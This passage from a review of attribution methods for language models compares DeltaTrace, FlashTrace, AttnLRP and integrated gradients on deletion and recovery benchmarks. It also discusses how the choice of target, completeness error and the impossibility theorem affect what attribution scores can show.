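Liang and colleagues ranked only the passage's tokens, while Pan and colleagues also ranked the rest of the prompt, including the question. If Information Flow Routes and AttnLRP gave high scores to the question, those tokens would have pushed the assignments out of the top 10%, which may explain most of the jump. FlashTrace's large lead disappeared after a change to the test that was unrelated to how the methods work.

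### DeltaTrace's results

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues released, which cover 13 tasks. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE of seven methods on ten tasks and the lowest MAS on eleven.

FlashTrace had the lowest RISE on the other three tasks, in which the model had to look up two, four or eight keys in a long text. Information Flow Routes had the lowest MAS for four keys, and FlashTrace for eight. The table also shows recovery, where the researchers measured it:

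| Task | FlashTrace RISE | DeltaTrace RISE | FlashTrace recovery | DeltaTrace recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up two keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46% | 67% |
| Look up four keys | 0.113 | 0.145 | 40% | 47% |
| Look up eight keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 8% | 14% |
| Find eight values for one key | 0.183 | 0.116 | 20% | 25% |
| MoreHopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 | | |
| MATH | 0.349 | 0.232 | | |

The tests give conflicting results on the first three tasks. DeltaTrace found more of the planted evidence, but masking the tokens it ranked highest lowered the response's score more slowly. This may be because the response's probability also depends on parts of the prompt that don't count as evidence, such as the question. Either measure alone would mislead a reader about which method was better overall.

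On HotpotQA, Liang and colleagues counted an example as a success only if a method found every supporting fact within 30% of the text. AttnLRP, an existing method that also needs only one backward pass per target, did best, succeeding on 42 of 48 examples. DeltaTrace and Information Flow Routes each succeeded on 41, and FlashTrace on 36.

On a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, the only comparison was between DeltaTrace and FlashTrace. DeltaTrace had the lower RISE on nine of 13 tasks and the lower MAS on 12.

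### How the choice of target affects the comparison

Pan and colleagues ran the competing methods on the answer alone, although the deletion test rescores both the reasoning and the answer. They attributed each answer token, averaged the results, discarded the scores on generated tokens and rescaled the prompt scores to sum to one.

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The special magic number for Paris is 4821". The model first writes in its reasoning that the number is 4821, then answers "4821". If leave-one-out removes the sentence but keeps the reasoning, the model can still copy the number from its own text, so the answer's probability barely changes and the sentence gets a score near zero. When the deletion test masks the same sentence, the probability of the reasoning drops sharply. Leave-one-out therefore fails the test, even though it correctly measured the sentence's effect on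 the answer with the reasoning held fixed.

This probably explains much of leave-one-out's poor performance. It recovered only 1% of the evidence when the model had to look up eight keys. If it had rescored the full response, it would have measured almost the same thing as the first steps of the deletion test.

Changing the target can have a larger effect than changing the method. On HotpotQA, FlashTrace's RISE was 0.033 when it explained the answer and 0.214 when it explained only the last token. FlashTrace and Information Flow Routes differed much less on the same task, at 0.033 and 0.074. On 133 programming exercises, FlashTrace had a RISE of 0.013 when it explained all of the generated code, while Information Flow Routes had 0.710 when it explained the last line. Both the method and the target differed in that test, so their effects can't be separated.

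DeltaTrace has the opposite advantage. For RISE and MAS, its target is the full response, as in the test. Like the test, it also replaces prompt tokens with the end-of-sequence token. The total it divides is the drop from the start of the deletion curve to its end. This is a sensible way to answer this question, but it means the test isn't independent of the method's design. A test with another masking token, or with natural replacements for the masked text, would show how far the advantage extends.

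Removing whole sentences to save time also put leave-one-out and the other removal methods at a disadvantage. All the tokens in a sentence share one score, so the deletion test masks "The special magic number for" along with the number. This probably worsens their RISE scores, but it shouldn't hurt recovery in the lookup tasks, where the entire planted sentence counts as evidence.

Integrated gradients ran out of memory on most of Pan and colleagues' examples, so they report no RISE or MAS scores for it. Its position on their chart of speed against faithfulness shows only its speed. Recomputing intermediate results would reduce the memory it needs, so testing it at this length may still be possible.

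Liang and colleagues include neither integrated gradients nor plain gradients, so neither paper shows how much its method gains over a single ordinary gradient on long reasoning. A useful control for DeltaTrace would multiply the gradient of the full response's span score by the change from the end-of-sequence embedding to the real token's embedding. This would keep the target and the masking token the same and change only the backward rules.

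In both papers, as in most attribution work, the developers tested their own method. They chose the tasks, the settings for competing methods and the measures to report. Most tasks had about 100 examples, and neither paper gives margins of error for its main comparisons. Differences like the one between DeltaTrace (0.1403) and FlashTrace (0.1427) on the longest variable chain are too small to interpret.

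### A correct total doesn't mean a correct ranking

Checking completeness might make these tests unnecessary, since integrated gradients scores should add up to a known difference. Nguyen measured whether a small completeness error predicted good results in deletion and insertion tests, using integrated gradients on short answers from OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model with the large completeness errors described earlier.

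For each target token, Nguyen masked or restored up to 12 positions in order of their attribution and compared the area under the resulting curve with that of five random orders. The attribution ranking beat the random ones for 91% of targets under deletion and 78% under insertion. The rank correlation between the completeness error and the advantage over random was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. Larger errors went with slightly worse rankings, but the error accounted for about 7% of the variation in ranks under deletion and 5% under insertion.

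The made-up scores for "noir" show that completeness error doesn't determine whether the ranking is correct. The correct scores from integrated gradients were 2 for "black" and 0.5 each for "dog" and "chien", for a total of 3. Scores of 1, 0.25 and 0.25 have a completeness error of 50% but keep the correct ranking. Scores of 0.5, 2 and 0.5 have no completeness error but wrongly rank "dog" first.

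Completeness is still useful for checking the calculation, but even an exact integral may not give the most faithful ranking. Nguyen's result also relies on a comparison with random orders, which are easy to beat. It shows that the rankings contain information about the model, but not that they contain more than a plain gradient would.

### What the impossibility theorem implies

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that complete and linear attribution methods can fail to beat random guessing on some tasks, such as identifying features that a model shouldn't rely on or finding a change to the input that would alter the model's decision. According to Nguyen, the result covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

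A function with a single input shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the real input 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = f(x) + h(x), \quad \text{where } h(x) = 2x - 2x^2$$

The function $h$ is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so a complete method gives it an attribution of 0. If the method is also linear, it must give $f$ and $g$ the same attribution, which is 1. But at $x = 1$, the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $g$ is −1, so a user can't tell from the attribution whether a small increase in $x$ will raise or lower the output.

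Plain gradients give 1 and −1, so for this question the method that needs less computation is also the better one. As in HETA's example, integrated gradients measures something different, the change in output from the baseline, which is 1 for both functions. DeltaTrace would also give both functions a score of 1, because with only one input, completeness alone determines the score.

The theorem shows that complete and linear methods can fail, not that they fail on every model or task, so it doesn't conflict with Nguyen's finding that most rankings beat random orders in a deletion test. Nguyen also argues that integrated gradients falls outside the theorem on the mixture-of-experts model because it isn't complete there. That is true of the scores the software produced, but falling outside the theorem gives no reason to expect the method to succeed.

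For generated text, the theorem mainly limits what users can infer from a score. In the example about Dave from Palm Coast, "lawyer" made "playing golf" more likely, with a score of 0.76. That score compares the word with one particular alternative or baseline, so users can't tell from it what would happen if Dave were a surgeon. To find out, they have to change the word and rescore the response, which takes a single forward pass.
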